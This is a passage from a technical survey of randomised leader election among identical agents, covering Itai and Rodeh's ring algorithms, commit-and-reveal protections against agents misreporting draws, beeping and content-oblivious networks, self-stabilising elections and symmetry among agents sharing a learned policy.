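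Suppose that two agents use X and four use Y. Pairing leaves over two Y agents. If the X agents pair up with these two, nobody is left over, so the method never isolates one agent. No method can isolate one agent under every port numbering. An adversary can divide the network into two halves, each with one X agent and two Y agents, so that each agent has a double in the other half. It then numbers the ports so that if a port of one agent leads to some other agent, the same-numbered port of its double leads to that other agent's double. Doubles draw the same bits and receive the same messages, so they stay in the same state forever.

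The general method repeatedly subtracts the smaller group from the larger, as in Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Groups of 2 and 3 lead to 1, while groups of 2 and 4 lead to 2. With more than two sources, only the greatest common divisor of all the group sizes matters. Groups of 6, 10 and 15 can therefore elect a leader, although any two of these sizes share a divisor above 1. Fraigniaud and colleagues' proof continues until every agent is in a different state, so with separate links the same condition also allows a strict order.

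These results apply directly to agents that share a random seed. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that computes its whole sequence of draws from a starting number, the seed. If eight identical agents start their generators from the same seed and use them in the same way, they all share one source. No agent has its own source, and the greatest common divisor is 8, so both conditions fail. Every draw is a tie, however long it is and however often the agents redraw, so the chance of electing a leader under broadcast is zero.

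Programmers often fix a seed so that they can repeat an experiment. This may be harmless in a simulation, where one generator can give each agent a different number in turn. But if they copy the same program and seed onto separate robots, each with its own generator, the robots can all draw the same numbers and remain tied.

Seeds that the agents choose at random can also coincide. The chance that they all differ follows from the same product, with k as the seed length. With eight agents and 16-bit seeds, the chance that two agents share a seed is about one in 2,340. Those two would tie in every exchange, no matter how many bits they drew. Under broadcast, the group could still elect an agent with a unique seed, but it could never rank all eight.

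### Agents that misreport their draws

Agents that share a reward gain nothing by lying about their draws, because they all benefit when the group settles quickly. An agent has a reason to lie if leading benefits the leader, for example when robots from two rival delivery companies meet at the doorway. If the largest number wins, an agent can report the largest possible number. The others can't prove that it lied, since an honest agent is as likely to draw that number as any other. If both robots cheat this way, they always tie.

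A different rule removes the advantage of reporting a high number. Suppose n agents already have places from 0 to n − 1 in a list, perhaps from an earlier exchange of draws. Each agent reports a number from 0 to n − 1. They add up the numbers and divide by n, and the remainder is the leader's place in the list. If one agent chooses its number uniformly at random, and the others choose theirs without knowing it, every remainder is equally likely, so no agent can raise its chance of becoming leader above 1/n by choosing a particular number.

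This protection disappears if an agent can see the others' numbers before reporting its own. With three agents, the one in place 2 might see the other two report 2 and 2. It then reports 1, which makes the sum 5 and the remainder 2, and it becomes the leader.

The usual remedy is to make the agents commit to their numbers before revealing them. Manuel Blum introduced this idea in the early 1980s for flipping a coin by telephone. In a common version, each agent attaches a long random string to its number and publishes a hash of the two, a code easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Once all the hashes have arrived, the agents reveal their numbers and strings, and everyone checks them against the hashes. An agent can't switch to another number without finding a second input with the same hash. The random string prevents the others from discovering the number early by trying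 every possibility.

A commitment fixes a number but doesn't make it random. If the largest number still won, an agent could commit to the largest one allowed, so the agents need the remainder rule as well. They also can't force anyone to reveal a number. The last agent to reveal can work out the result before the others and stay silent if it has lost. If the others then restart, it gets another chance. With eight agents, one restart raises its chance of leading from 1/8 to 15/64, and with unlimited restarts it can wait until it wins.

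The others could instead continue without the silent agent. That agent loses its chance to lead, but withdrawing its number can still change the result in favour of an ally. In an anonymous group, it may also be able to return unrecognised in a later election. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that if half or more of the participants may cheat, no procedure with a fixed number of rounds can guarantee a perfectly fair coin flip.

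In 2013 Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev and Joseph Halpern designed elections for agents that each want to lead but would rather have any leader than none. Every agent has the same chance of winning, and no agent acting alone can improve its chance by breaking the rules. An agent that detects cheating stops the election, which leaves the group without a leader. This threat does not deter an agent that would rather have no leader than follow a rival, or one that misreports its draws because of a fault.

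## Electing a leader on a ring of known size

When every message reaches every agent, the agents can compare all their draws at once. On a ring, a draw has to pass from one process to the next, so sending it to everyone takes about n messages, or about n² if all n processes send one. Itai and Rodeh's election algorithms need far fewer than n² messages because most processes either never send a draw of their own or soon drop out. Their main versions assume that every process knows n exactly.

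### Counting pebbles in a synchronous ring

In the synchronous version, messages travel clockwise and cross one link per time slot. The election runs in phases of n slots, which is exactly the time a message needs to go once round the ring. All n processes are active at first, and every process keeps track of a, the number still active. A phase has three steps:

1. Each active process becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. Each candidate sends a pebble, which is a one-bit message, to its clockwise neighbour.
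2. Every process counts the pebbles that reach it and passes them on. A candidate also counts its own pebble, and removes it when it returns.
3. All processes now have the same count, c. If c = 1, the only candidate becomes the leader. If c is larger, the candidates stay active, the others drop out, and a becomes c. If c = 0, the same processes try again.

Pebbles are unlabelled, but a candidate can recognise its own pebble from when it arrives, because only that pebble can reach the candidate exactly n slots after the phase began.

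Suppose A, B, C and D stand clockwise around a ring of four. One possible run is:

| Phase | Active processes | Chance of becoming a candidate | Candidates | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 1/4 | A, C | 2 |
| 2 | A, C | 1/2 | none | 0 |
| 3 | A, C | 1/2 | A | 1 |

In phase 1, B and D each see two pebbles, while A and C each see one and add their own. A and C are now the only active processes. They are on opposite sides of the ring, so a deterministic program could keep them in the same state forever. In phase 2 no pebble moves, so every process knows that none became a candidate. In phase 3 A's pebble passes B, C and D and returns, so A becomes the leader. The run takes 12 slots and 12 one-bit messages.

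To find the average number of phases, let p(a, c) be the probability that exactly c of the a active processes become candidates, and let L(a) be the expected number of phases from that point. Then L(1) = 0, and for larger a

p(a, c) = (a choose c) × (1/a)ᶜ × (1 − 1/a)ᵃ⁻ᶜ

L(a) = 1 + p(a, 0) L(a) + p(a, 1) L(1) + p(a, 2) L(2) + … + p(a, a) L(a)

The 1 counts the current phase, and the other terms give the expected number of phases after it. With two active processes, the chances of zero, one and two candidates are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. So L(2) = 1 + L(2)/4 + L(2)/4, which gives L(2) = 2, the same average as for the two robots with fair coins.

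With three active processes, the chances of zero to three candidates are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27, so

L(3) = 1 + (8/27) L(3) + (6/27) × 2 + (1/27) L(3)

This simplifies to (18/27) L(3) = 39/27, so L(3) = 13/6 ≈ 2.17. The average grows little after that. It is 65/29 ≈ 2.24 for four processes, and Itai and Rodeh prove that it approaches 2.4417 for large rings. *Asymptotic Analysis of a Leader Election Algorithm* (2006) gives the limit as 2.441715879. Even in a huge ring, the first phase produces one candidate on average. The chance of exactly one candidate is about 1/e ≈ 0.37, and when there are more, there are usually two or three.

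Each phase takes n slots, so the election takes about 2.44n slots on average. A phase produces a × 1/a = 1 pebble on average, which crosses n links, so the processes send about 2.44n bits in total. A ring of 1,000 processes needs about 2,440 slots and 2,440 bits. Raising the candidate probability to about 1.065/a would speed up elections on large rings by only about 0.3%.

Itai and Rodeh also describe a faster version that uses the positions of the pebbles as well as their number. In every phase, each process sends a pebble with probability q/n and records the slots in which pebbles pass. If A and B send pebbles on the ring of four, all four processes record different patterns. Each process can work out the others' patterns by rotating its own, and the process whose pattern comes first in a fixed order becomes the leader. If A and C send pebbles, opposite processes record the same pattern,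 and all four try again.

On large rings, this version takes about 1/(1 − e^(−q)) phases and q/(1 − e^(−q)) bits per process on average. For q = 1, both averages are about 1.58. For q = 0.1, the processes send about 1.05 bits each but need 10.5 phases. Each process also needs about n bits of memory for the patterns, whereas a pebble count fits in about log n bits.

### Elections without a shared clock

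In an asynchronous ring, a process that has seen no pebble can't tell whether there are no candidates or the pebbles are late. Itai and Rodeh therefore use a different election, in which every active process sends a bit in every round. An active process does the following:

1. It draws 0 or 1 with equal probability and sends the bit clockwise to the next active process. Inactive processes in between only relay it.
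2. It waits for the bit of the active process before it, and drops out if it drew 0 and that process drew 1.

Each link delivers messages in the order they were sent, so the fifth bit a process receives belongs to the fifth round, however late it arrives.

Suppose A, B, C and D draw 1, 0, 0 and 1. B drops out because it drew 0 and A drew 1. C also drew 0 but stays because B drew 0. In the next round, B relays A's bit to C.

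A process drops out with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so on average a quarter of the active processes drop out in each round. They can't all drop out, because a process that draws 1 always stays active, and if no process draws 1, none drops out. Once only one process is active, it receives its own bit and stays active.

After t rounds, about n × (3/4)ᵗ processes remain active on average, until the number gets close to one. A ring of 1,024 gets there after about 24 rounds. But the last active process can't tell from the bits alone that it is the last, because a long run of matching bits could also come from another process. Itai and Rodeh therefore have the processes run a fixed number of rounds, about 5 log₂ n, and then check the result. For 1,024 processes this is 50 rounds, and by their bound, the chance that more than one process is still active is below one in 5,000.

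In the verification phase, each process that is still active sends a counter round the ring, and every process the counter passes adds one to it. If A is the only active process on a ring of four, its counter returns with a value of 4, which shows that no other process is active, and A becomes the leader. If A and C are both active, each receives the other's counter with a value of only 2, and the processes start again.

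Every link carries one bit per round, so the 50 rounds take 51,200 bits, and a single counter adds about 10,000. With a shared clock, the pebble election would need about 2,500 bits on the same ring. Some of this difference is unavoidable because, without further assumptions, any election on an asynchronous ring needs on the order of n log n messages on average.

*Asynchronous Bounded Expected Delay Networks* (Bakhshi, Endrullis and colleagues, 2010) reduces the average to the order of n by assuming that the processes know an upper limit on the average message delay, though a single message can still take arbitrarily long. Each process starts idle and, at every tick of its own clock, wakes with a small probability and sends a message with the count 1. An idle process that receives a message drops out for good. It forwards that message and any later ones, setting the count to one more than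 the highest it has received. An awake process removes any message it receives. If the count is n, every other process has dropped out, so it becomes the leader. Otherwise it becomes idle again.

As processes drop out, the remaining idle ones wake more often, which keeps the overall rate of waking steady. The designers set that rate so that a new message is likely, but not certain, to start in the time a message takes to go round the ring. If the rate were much higher, awake processes would keep removing one another's messages, and if it were much lower, the processes would spend most of their time waiting.

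### Checking the result and starting again

The verification phase is an example of a general method. Itai and Rodeh prove a lemma showing how to turn an unreliable election on a ring of known size into one that succeeds with probability one. The unreliable election only has to end with probability one and elect exactly one leader with some probability p > 0. Otherwise, it may end with several leaders or none.

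Each leader sends a message round the ring with a counter, and recognises its own message when the counter reads n. The message also records whether it has passed another leader, and if it has, the processes start again. If there is no leader, no process sends this message, so the processes also run a standard procedure to detect when every process has stopped and no messages are still travelling. If this happens without a leader, they start again.

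If each attempt uses new random bits and succeeds with probability p, the processes need 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of failing forever is zero, as with redrawing after a tie. An election with a 1/100 chance of success per attempt therefore ends correctly with probability one, after 100 attempts on average. The chance that it needs more than 1,000 attempts is about one in 23,000.

Even a crude election works on a ring of known size. Every process declares itself leader with probability 1/n, without exchanging any messages. Exactly one process does so with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is always above 1/e, so the election takes fewer than e ≈ 2.72 attempts on average. In a synchronous ring, one phase of pebbles is enough to check each attempt. The full pebble election follows the same procedure, but when a phase produces several candidates, it continues with only those candidates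 instead of restarting with all n processes. On large rings, this reduces the average only from 2.72 phases to 2.44.

The method needs every condition of the lemma. If an attempt could run forever, the processes might never start another. If each process had only one random bit, a second attempt would repeat the first. And a process that didn't know n couldn't recognise its own message by its counter. *Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Rings* (2024) derives from another of Itai and Rodeh's results that, when n is unknown, no terminating election has even a small guaranteed chance of success on every ring.

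### Why attempts need numbers

Messages from a failed attempt may still be travelling when the next one begins, so Itai and Rodeh suggest numbering the attempts. Fokkink and Pang (2006), in *Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings*, show what can go wrong without numbers. They use an asynchronous election from Itai and Rodeh's original 1981 paper, in which every process draws a random identity between 1 and k and sends it clockwise. An active process that receives a message compares the identity in it with its own:

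- If the identity in the message is larger, the process becomes passive and passes the message on. From then on it only relays messages.
- If it is smaller, the process removes the message.
- If the two are equal but the message's hop counter is below n, another process has drawn the same identity. The process marks the message as "dirty" and passes it on.
- If the hop counter is n, the process has received its own message. It becomes the leader if the message is clean. If it is dirty, the process draws a new identity and begins another round.

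Only the processes that tied for the largest identity take part in the next round. With k = n, the election takes at most e × n/(n − 1) rounds on average. Most messages soon reach a process with a larger identity, which discards them, so a round takes on the order of n log n messages instead of n².

Suppose P, Q and R stand clockwise around a ring of three whose links can deliver messages out of order. P and Q draw 9 and R draws 5. R's message is slow, and both 9s overtake it on the link from R to P. The 9s make R passive and return to P and Q marked as dirty, so P and Q draw again and get 3 and 2. P should now win. But then R's old 5 arrives and makes both P and Q passive, because it is larger than 3 and 2. All three agents are now passive, so none can become the leader, and the messages circle the ring forever.

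Round numbers prevent this. Each message carries the number of the round in which its sender drew the identity, and processes compare round numbers before identities. R's 5 comes from round 1, so P removes it in round 2, even though 5 is larger than 3.

Fokkink and Pang prove that round numbers are unnecessary if every link delivers messages in order, because an old message then arrives before a newer one. They also report that, with only two possible identities, the election works without round numbers even if links reorder messages. The failure on the ring of three needs at least three possible identities, since R's identity has to lie between the old and new identities of the other two agents.

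In a second simplification, a process draws a new identity as soon as it receives a message with its own identity and a hop counter below n, instead of waiting for its own message to return. This makes the dirty mark unnecessary too. On rings of two and three processes, this version was also more likely to have elected a leader after a given number of steps.

An election on a two-way ring needs only the last binary digit of the round number. In the algorithm that Bakhshi, Fokkink and colleagues describe in *Leader Election in Anonymous Rings*, each active process compares its identity with those of the nearest active processes on both sides, and drops out if either is larger. Two messages travelling to the same process from the same side always belong to consecutive rounds, so their last digits differ. A computer search showed that without this digit, which the designers first thought they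 could omit, a run can end without a leader. They found a similar failure in a related election on a one-way ring when they used only one digit for the round number.

### What model checking adds

The computer searches used model checkers, programs that explore every state a system can reach, including every order in which messages might arrive. A probabilistic model checker also calculates how likely each result is. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), randomised distributed algorithms, including leader elections, were an early application of these programs.

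Fokkink and Pang checked their simplified elections with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They could do this only after removing the round numbers, which grow without limit and so create infinitely many states. PRISM confirmed that exactly one leader emerges with probability one, on rings of up to four processes for the first simplification and up to five for the second. Larger rings exceeded the computer's memory. They checked the first simplification before they had a written proof, to confirm their intuition that it worked. Their written proofs cover rings of every size, but no theorem prover had verified them, so the checks still gave some extra assurance.

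PRISM's *Asynchronous Leader Election Protocol* covers a version of the random-bit election that sends counters after every round. On rings of three to eight processes, the protocol never elects two leaders, and it elects one with probability one. The average number of rounds is the same for the best and the worst order of message delivery, so an adversary that controls the delays can't increase it. The model grows from 364 states for three processes to 18.7 million for eight.

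PRISM's *Synchronous Leader Election Protocol* checks an election in which each process draws a random number and sends it all the way round the ring. The process with the highest number that occurs only once wins, so if three processes draw 9, 9 and 4, the one with 4 leads. With three processes and two possible numbers, an attempt succeeds with probability 3/4 under this rule, compared with 3/8 if the highest number drawn had to be unique.

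The number of states grows so quickly that checking one ring size at a time can't establish that an election works on every size. *Verifying Almost-Sure Termination for Randomized Distributed Algorithms* (Enea, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computer-assisted proofs that an algorithm ends with probability one, even if its states can grow without limit. The paper applies the method to consensus algorithms, some of which tolerate processes that crash or behave maliciously.

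### Fewer messages in a complete network

In a complete network, a leader can emerge without most processes sending anything. Kutten, Pandurangan and colleagues (2012), in *Sublinear Bounds for Randomized Leader Election*, give a synchronous election that takes two rounds:

1. Each of the n processes becomes a candidate with probability 2 ln n / n, which gives about 2 ln n candidates. The others immediately record that they are not the leader. Each candidate draws a rank between 1 and n⁴ and sends it to about 2√(n ln n) randomly chosen processes, its referees.
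2. Each referee tells the highest-ranked candidate it has heard from that it has won. A candidate becomes the leader if all its referees do so.

The candidate with the highest rank wins at every referee it contacts. Any other candidate loses if it shares a referee with that candidate. Two candidates share about 4 ln n referees on average, so the chance that they share none is at most about 1/n⁴. The same effect makes ties between random draws surprisingly common, but here the overlap helps elect a single leader.

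In a network of a million processes, about 28 candidates have 7,434 referees each. The candidates send about 205,000 messages, and the referees send at most that many replies, so the total is well below a million. The saving appears only in large networks. With 1,000 processes, the candidates alone send about 2,300 messages on average.

This election may also fail, for example if there are no candidates or if two of them tie for the highest rank. Kutten and colleagues prove that it succeeds "with high probability", meaning that the chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/n. They also prove that any election whose chance of success stays above 1/e by a fixed margin needs on the order of √n messages. The processes can reach a 1/e chance without sending any messages if each declares itself leader with probability 1/n.

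Checking the result and restarting also works here, but the check cancels the saving in messages. In a third round, every process that has elected itself leader can announce this to all the others, which takes n − 1 messages per announcement. Every process can then count the leaders, and they all start again unless there is exactly one. The election now succeeds with probability one.

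## Elections when the group size is unknown or signals are minimal

A process that doesn't know n can't recognise its own message by its hop counter, and random draws can't make up for this.

A program written for a ring of two might have each process draw a random bit and send it clockwise. A process that drew 1 and received 0 becomes the leader, one that drew 0 and received 1 becomes a follower, and both then stop. If the bits match, both draw again. On a ring of two, this works just like the robots' coins. On a ring of 40, each process has a 1/4 chance of becoming a leader in the first round, so ten do on average. By Itai and Rodeh's formula for how often neighbouring bits differ, the chance that fewer than two leaders emerge in that round is about one in 700 million.

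### Why every such program fails on a large enough ring

Itai and Rodeh prove that any program that must stop by itself on rings of every size has the same flaw. Suppose a program elects one leader on a ring of n agents with positive probability. Then some finite run of t steps, with particular draws and messages, correctly elects one leader and has probability γ > 0.

Joining m copies of the small ring makes one large ring. A message crosses at most one link per step, so the first t steps of a process depend only on its own draws and those of the t processes before it. If these processes all happen to make the same draws as their counterparts on the small ring, the last one receives the same messages as its counterpart, so it cannot detect that the ring is larger and stops with the same result.

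A process that receives the right messages behaves like its counterpart with probability at least γ. About t processes have to do this one after another, so a given stretch repeats the run with probability at least γᵗ. The large ring contains at least m/t separate stretches, rounded down, and their draws are independent. Therefore

P(no stretch repeats the small ring's run) ≤ (1 − γᵗ)^⌊m/t⌋

γ and t do not depend on m, so the bound tends to zero as m grows. If γ = 1/2 and t = 10, each stretch repeats the run with probability at least 1/1,024. The bound is then 38% for 10,000 copies and about 0.006% for 100,000.

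Itai and Rodeh state this theorem for programs that compute the ring's size. These programs fail because a stretch that repeats the run reports the wrong size. The theorem also rules out elections, because a leader could compute the ring's size by sending a message around it. On a large ring, an election program almost surely stops with several leaders, each in its own stretch.

*Time and Communication Complexity of Leader Election in Anonymous Networks* extends the result to synchronous networks with unlimited message sizes. If the processes don't know n, no program can guarantee even a small fixed chance of successfully reaching a final result within a time limit that depends on n. However long a process waits, it may not yet have heard from another process that is far away. In the broadcast model, no process is far away, and each one can find n by counting the messages in the first round.

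### Knowing the size to within a factor of two

The processes don't need the exact value of n. The obstacle is a ring and its double. A ring of 2N covers a ring of N, so a program that can elect one leader on the smaller ring can elect two on the larger one if opposite processes happen to make the same draws. The range from N to 2N − 1 contains no ring together with its double, and Itai and Rodeh show that knowing n lies in this range is enough. Their synchronous election has three stages:

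1. Selection lasts 2N − 1 slots. Each process becomes a candidate with probability 1/(2N) and, if it does, sends a bit clockwise. Candidates remove any bit that reaches them, and the others forward it. If there are no candidates, every process hears nothing and they all repeat this stage.
2. The first check lasts N − 1 slots. The candidates send bits again. A single candidate's bit needs n slots to return, so it hears nothing. If there are several candidates, two of them are at most N − 1 links apart, so at least one receives another's bit.
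3. The second check lasts 2N − 1 slots. Any candidate that received a bit sends an alarm round the ring, and all the processes start again. If there is no alarm, the only candidate becomes the leader.

For N = 5, the ring can have five to nine processes. On a ring of nine, two candidates might be four links apart one way and five the other, so one of their bits arrives within the four slots of the first check. On a ring of ten, opposite candidates are five links apart both ways, so both bits would arrive one slot too late and both candidates would become leaders.

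The election takes at most 10n + N − 1 bits and 35N slots on average. Afterwards, the leader can send a bit round the ring twice, and every process learns n from the time between the two passes.

If processes know only an upper bound U on the ring's size, they can't rule out errors when the possible sizes include both some size and its double, but they can make errors rare. Each process could draw a long random number and send it U links clockwise, so that every process receives all the numbers and the one with the largest becomes leader. With U = 1,000, 29-bit numbers keep the chance of a tie for the largest below one in a million on a ring of 1,000 processes and on every smaller ring. But the processes can't detect such a tie and redraw, because a process can't tell its own number from an equal one drawn by another process.

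### Elections that settle without an announcement

An eventual election avoids the impossibility result because no process has to decide that the outcome is final. Itai and Rodeh use a related idea to find the size n of a ring. Each process starts with the estimate k = 2 and sends a message containing k and a random bit across k links. If k = n, the message returns to its sender. If k is too small, the message ends at another process, whose own bit differs from the message's half the time. A mismatch proves that the estimate is too small, and the receiver raises it.

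The processes repeat this test many times for each estimate. Eventually all messages stop, and the chance that the final estimate is wrong is at most 2^(−nr/2), where r sets the number of tests. For n = 8 and r = 5, this is about one in a million. An outside observer could see that the messages have stopped, but a process on the ring can't detect whether another is on its way.

*Time and Communication Complexity of Leader Election in Anonymous Networks* presents an eventual election algorithm that works on networks of any shape and needs no knowledge of the network. Each process uses an estimate of the network's size to draw a random name, then attaches the estimate to that name. Later estimates can replace earlier ones, so a leader may lose its status. The election settles on one leader with high probability, but the proven time bound for n processes grows faster than n⁸, which would be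 more than 10¹⁶ rounds for 100 processes.

### Electing a leader with beeps

Very simple devices may be unable to send numbers at all. In the beeping model, each process either beeps or listens in every round. A listener hears a beep if at least one neighbour beeps, but it can't tell one beep from several. Vacus and Ziccardi (2025), in *Minimalist Leader Election Under Weak Communication*, give an eventual election for this model in which each process has only six states. It is waiting, beeping or frozen, and in each case it is either a leader or a non-leader. All processes start as waiting leaders and follow these rules:

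- A waiting leader that hears nothing beeps in the next round with probability p, for example 1/2. Otherwise it keeps waiting.
- A waiting leader that hears a beep becomes a non-leader and beeps in the next round.
- A waiting non-leader beeps in the next round if it hears a beep, and otherwise keeps waiting.
- After beeping, a process is frozen for one round, in which it ignores all beeps. Then it waits again.

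Suppose two linked processes are both leaders. If only one beeps, the other stops being a leader and repeats the beep, but the first is frozen for that round and doesn't hear it. If both beep or both stay silent, they remain leaders and try again. In larger networks, each leader's beeps spread outwards in waves, and the frozen round stops a wave from turning back. A wave removes the leaders it reaches, and two waves that meet cancel out.

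Vacus and Ziccardi prove that at least one leader always remains by counting how often each process has beeped. The difference between two processes' counts equals the net number of waves travelling along any path from one to the other, so a process can hear and respond to a neighbour only if the neighbour's count is already one higher than its own. A leader with the highest count therefore can't be removed. Non-leaders beep only in response to a neighbour, so they can't raise the highest count, and at least one leader always has that count.

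The extra leaders disappear because their counts drift apart at random. A path of d links can carry at most d waves, so the counts of two surviving leaders can't differ by more than the distance between them. Let D be the diameter, the largest distance between any two processes. The random difference between two counts typically takes about D² rounds to reach D, and Vacus and Ziccardi prove that with high probability one leader remains after on the order of D² log n rounds. If the processes know D, setting p = 1/(D + 1) reduces this to the order of D log n, because beeps are then rare enough for one leader's wave to cross the network before another leader beeps.

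Other beeping elections finish in about D + log n rounds and detect that they have finished. However, they require unique names or knowledge of n, and each process needs at least on the order of n states. In complete networks, *The Computational Power of Beeps* (2015) shows that the number of states needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted chance of error. Each additional state can therefore cut the error by a constant factor.

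The six-state election also depends on starting in a correct initial state. Suppose a fault leaves a ring of four with no leaders, one process beeping, the process behind it frozen, and the other two waiting. The beep then travels round the ring forever. Each process hears a regular signal that could have come from a leader, so none can detect the fault.

### Messages that carry no reliable content

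In *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity*, Chang, Chen and Zhou (2025) study networks where an adversary can change the content of every message. It can also delay messages for any finite time, but it can't create or destroy them. A process learns only that a message has arrived and through which port, so every message is effectively a pulse. Because messages can be delayed, a process learns nothing from silence, unlike in the beeping model.

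A network is symmetric about a link if removing the link leaves two identical halves, with the link's two ends in matching positions. The line A–B–C–D is symmetric about the link between B and C. Chang and colleagues prove that no terminating randomised election on such a network succeeds with probability above 1/2, even if every process knows the layout.

The simplest case is two processes joined by one link. Once a process's random draws are fixed, its behaviour depends only on how many pulses it has received. If it kept receiving pulses forever, it would either eventually stop as leader or follower, or never stop. Since a decision is final, any decision it makes in the real election must match the one in this hypothetical run. The other process can therefore influence only whether and when it decides.

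Let L be the probability that a process's draws lead it to stop as leader, and F the probability that they lead it to stop as follower. L + F is at most 1, and the two processes draw independently, so

P(one leader and one follower) ≤ 2LF ≤ 1/2

Two identical processes can elect a leader with probability 1/2 by flipping one coin each and sending nothing, as in the two-player XOR game with private randomness. Larger symmetric networks can't do better. If one could, two processes could each simulate half of it and exceed the limit for a pair. Deterministic programs that must terminate fail even if the processes have unique names.

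Processes in a tree (a network without loops) can elect a leader without random draws if the tree is not symmetric about any link and they all know its shape. On a line of five, each end process sends two pulses to its neighbour, which passes on one. Only the middle process receives a pulse from both sides, so it becomes the leader and sends pulses outwards to tell the others to stop. A similar program works on a line of three. But if the processes know only that the line has either three or five members, no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader and terminate, even if the processes have unique names.

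A second route between processes lets a leader send a number as a series of pulses along one route and use the other to signal that the series is complete. *Content-Oblivious Leader Election in 2-Edge-Connected Networks* (Chalopin, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives a terminating election for every network that stays connected when any one link is removed. The processes have unique names and know an upper bound on n.

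*Non-Uniform Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Oriented Asynchronous Rings* (Chalopin, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaces names with random draws in anonymous rings whose processes agree on which way is clockwise. If the processes know an upper bound U on the ring's size, each sends on the order of log² U pulses. The election terminates with a chance of error of at most 1/Uᶜ. The designer can choose any positive c, but a larger c requires more pulses.

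### Recovering from any starting state

A self-stabilising election reaches a single leader from any starting state, even if a fault has corrupted the memory of every process. The processes must create a leader if there is none and remove extra ones. In *Informative Trains*, Blin, Gay and Ziccardi (2026) do both by adding a counter to the waves of the six-state election. The processes work in synchronous rounds, read their neighbours' states, and share a number N that is at least 5 and at least 1 + log₂ n.

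Each leader continually sends out trains of N wagons. A wagon carries one binary digit and its position in the train, and each process holds only two wagons at a time. The train's digits form a counter that rises as the train moves. Trains from a working leader reach the edge of the network before their counters overflow at 2ᴺ. If there is no leader, old trains keep circulating until their counters overflow, and a process that detects an overflow becomes a leader.

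To remove extra leaders, each leader marks a new train with probability 1/4ᴺ. A marked train can overtake unmarked ones, and it removes any other leader that is sending an unmarked train when it arrives. Two marked trains that collide cancel out. One leader survives alone after the following sequence:

1. No leader marks a train for long enough that all older marked trains overflow and disappear.
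2. One leader marks a train.
3. No other leader marks one until that train has crossed the whole network.

The marks must be rare, or several leaders would keep sending marked trains at once. A leader can make them rare using one stored bit and two random bits per round. It sets the stored bit to 1 with probability 1/4 and, in each later round, keeps it at 1 with probability 1/4. After N rounds the bit is still 1 with probability 1/4ᴺ.

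The sequence takes on the order of 2ᴺ rounds and succeeds with probability at least a constant times 1/4ᴺ, so repeating it on the order of 4ᴺ log n times is enough to succeed with high probability. When N is close to log₂ n, this takes on the order of n³ log n rounds in total, and a single leader eventually emerges with probability one. A larger N also works but takes longer.

Memory grows only with log log n. For 1,000 processes, N can be 11, and a position in the train fits in four bits. Each process then needs about 16 bits to store two wagons and its other variables. The algorithm trades speed for this low memory use, since each leader marks only one train in 4.2 million. The processes also have to keep sending trains after the election has settled, because they can't detect that it has.

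### When processes mishear beeps

Real receivers sometimes miss a beep or report one that nobody sent. In *Noisy Beeping Networks*, Ashkenazi, Gelles and Leshem (2019) model these errors by having each listener hear the opposite of the truth with probability ε < 1/2, independently in every round. They point out that this noise breaks almost all existing beeping algorithms. In the six-state election, one false beep can remove the last leader, and the rules never create another. If ε is 1%, a waiting leader hears a false beep about once in every 100 silent rounds.

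Ashkenazi and colleagues make beeps reliable by replacing each round with a block of rounds. A process that wants to beep sends a random codeword, a pattern with equal numbers of beeps and silences. Any two codewords differ in at least a fixed fraction of positions. The listeners count the beeps in the block.

In a block of 100 rounds, with ε = 5% and codewords that differ in at least 40 places, a listener hears about five false beeps if nobody sends a codeword and about 50 beeps if one agent does. Two senders with different codewords beep in at least 70 of the rounds between them, and the listener hears at least 68 beeps on average. With thresholds of 25 and 60, the listener can usually tell whether there are no senders, one or several, which a single round doesn't allow even without noise.

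Blocks on the order of log n rounds make the chance of a mistake at most a power of 1/n. They can't be much shorter, because noise corrupts all b rounds of a block with probability εᵇ. Applied to a fast beeping election, this method gives one that terminates in on the order of D log n + log² n rounds and succeeds with high probability. The processes have to know n. The best lower bound that Ashkenazi and colleagues cite is D + log n, so a faster election may exist.

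No terminating election can eliminate the error under this kind of noise. If a process stops as leader after making certain random draws and hearing a certain pattern of beeps, there is a positive chance that two processes both make those draws and hear that pattern, whatever the other one sends, and so both stop as leader.

Processes can also send ordinary messages over noisy beeps, but this takes many beeping rounds if they have many neighbours. *Optimal Message-Passing with Noisy Beeps* (2023) reports that Ashkenazi and colleagues' method needs on the order of Δ log n × min(n, Δ²) beeping rounds for each round of messages, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours.

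Signals can also vary in strength. In *Weighted Beeping Networks* (Kowalski and Mosteiro, 2026), a listener hears a beep only if the combined strength of its neighbours' signals reaches 1, so two signals of strength 0.6 are audible only when combined. Kowalski and Mosteiro show how to run any beeping algorithm of polynomial length as if only the sufficiently strong links existed, using about log n times as many rounds. An election therefore still works if the strong links connect the whole network.

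### What each kind of election can promise

| What the processes know | What they hear | What an election can promise |
|---|---|---|
| The exact size n of a ring | Full messages | A final result, correct with probability one |
| That n lies between N and 2N − 1 on a ring | Full messages | A final result, correct with probability one |
| Only an upper bound on the size of a ring | Full messages, or pulses if they agree which way is clockwise | A final result with a small chance of error |
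| Nothing about the network | Full messages | An eventual leader with high probability, but no final result with a guaranteed chance of success |
| Nothing about the network | Silence or a beep | An eventual leader with probability one after a clean start |
| A number N of at least 5 and at least 1 + log₂ n | Their neighbours' states | An eventual leader with probability one from any starting state |
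| The full layout, which is symmetric about a link | Pulses | A final result that is correct at most half the time |
| The size n | Beeps that each listener may mishear | A final result with a small chance of error |

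## Why agents that share one learned policy choose the same action

Agents that learn a shared policy still face the obstacle that stops identical processes from electing a leader. Two agents that share a policy and receive the same observation assign the same probability to every action. Training changes every copy of the policy in the same way, so these probabilities stay equal however long training lasts. After training, engineers often have each agent take its most probable action. The two agents then choose the same action and always score zero in the XOR game.

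Exchanging messages does not by itself let the agents choose different actions. Many systems pass messages through a graph neural network, in which every agent repeatedly combines its neighbours' messages and updates its own state with one shared function. In *Universally Expressive Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Barrett and Pretorius (2022) prove that two agents get the same output if their observations are equal and a symmetry of the communication network maps one agent to the other. The argument is the same as for the ring, except that the update function is learned instead of programmed.

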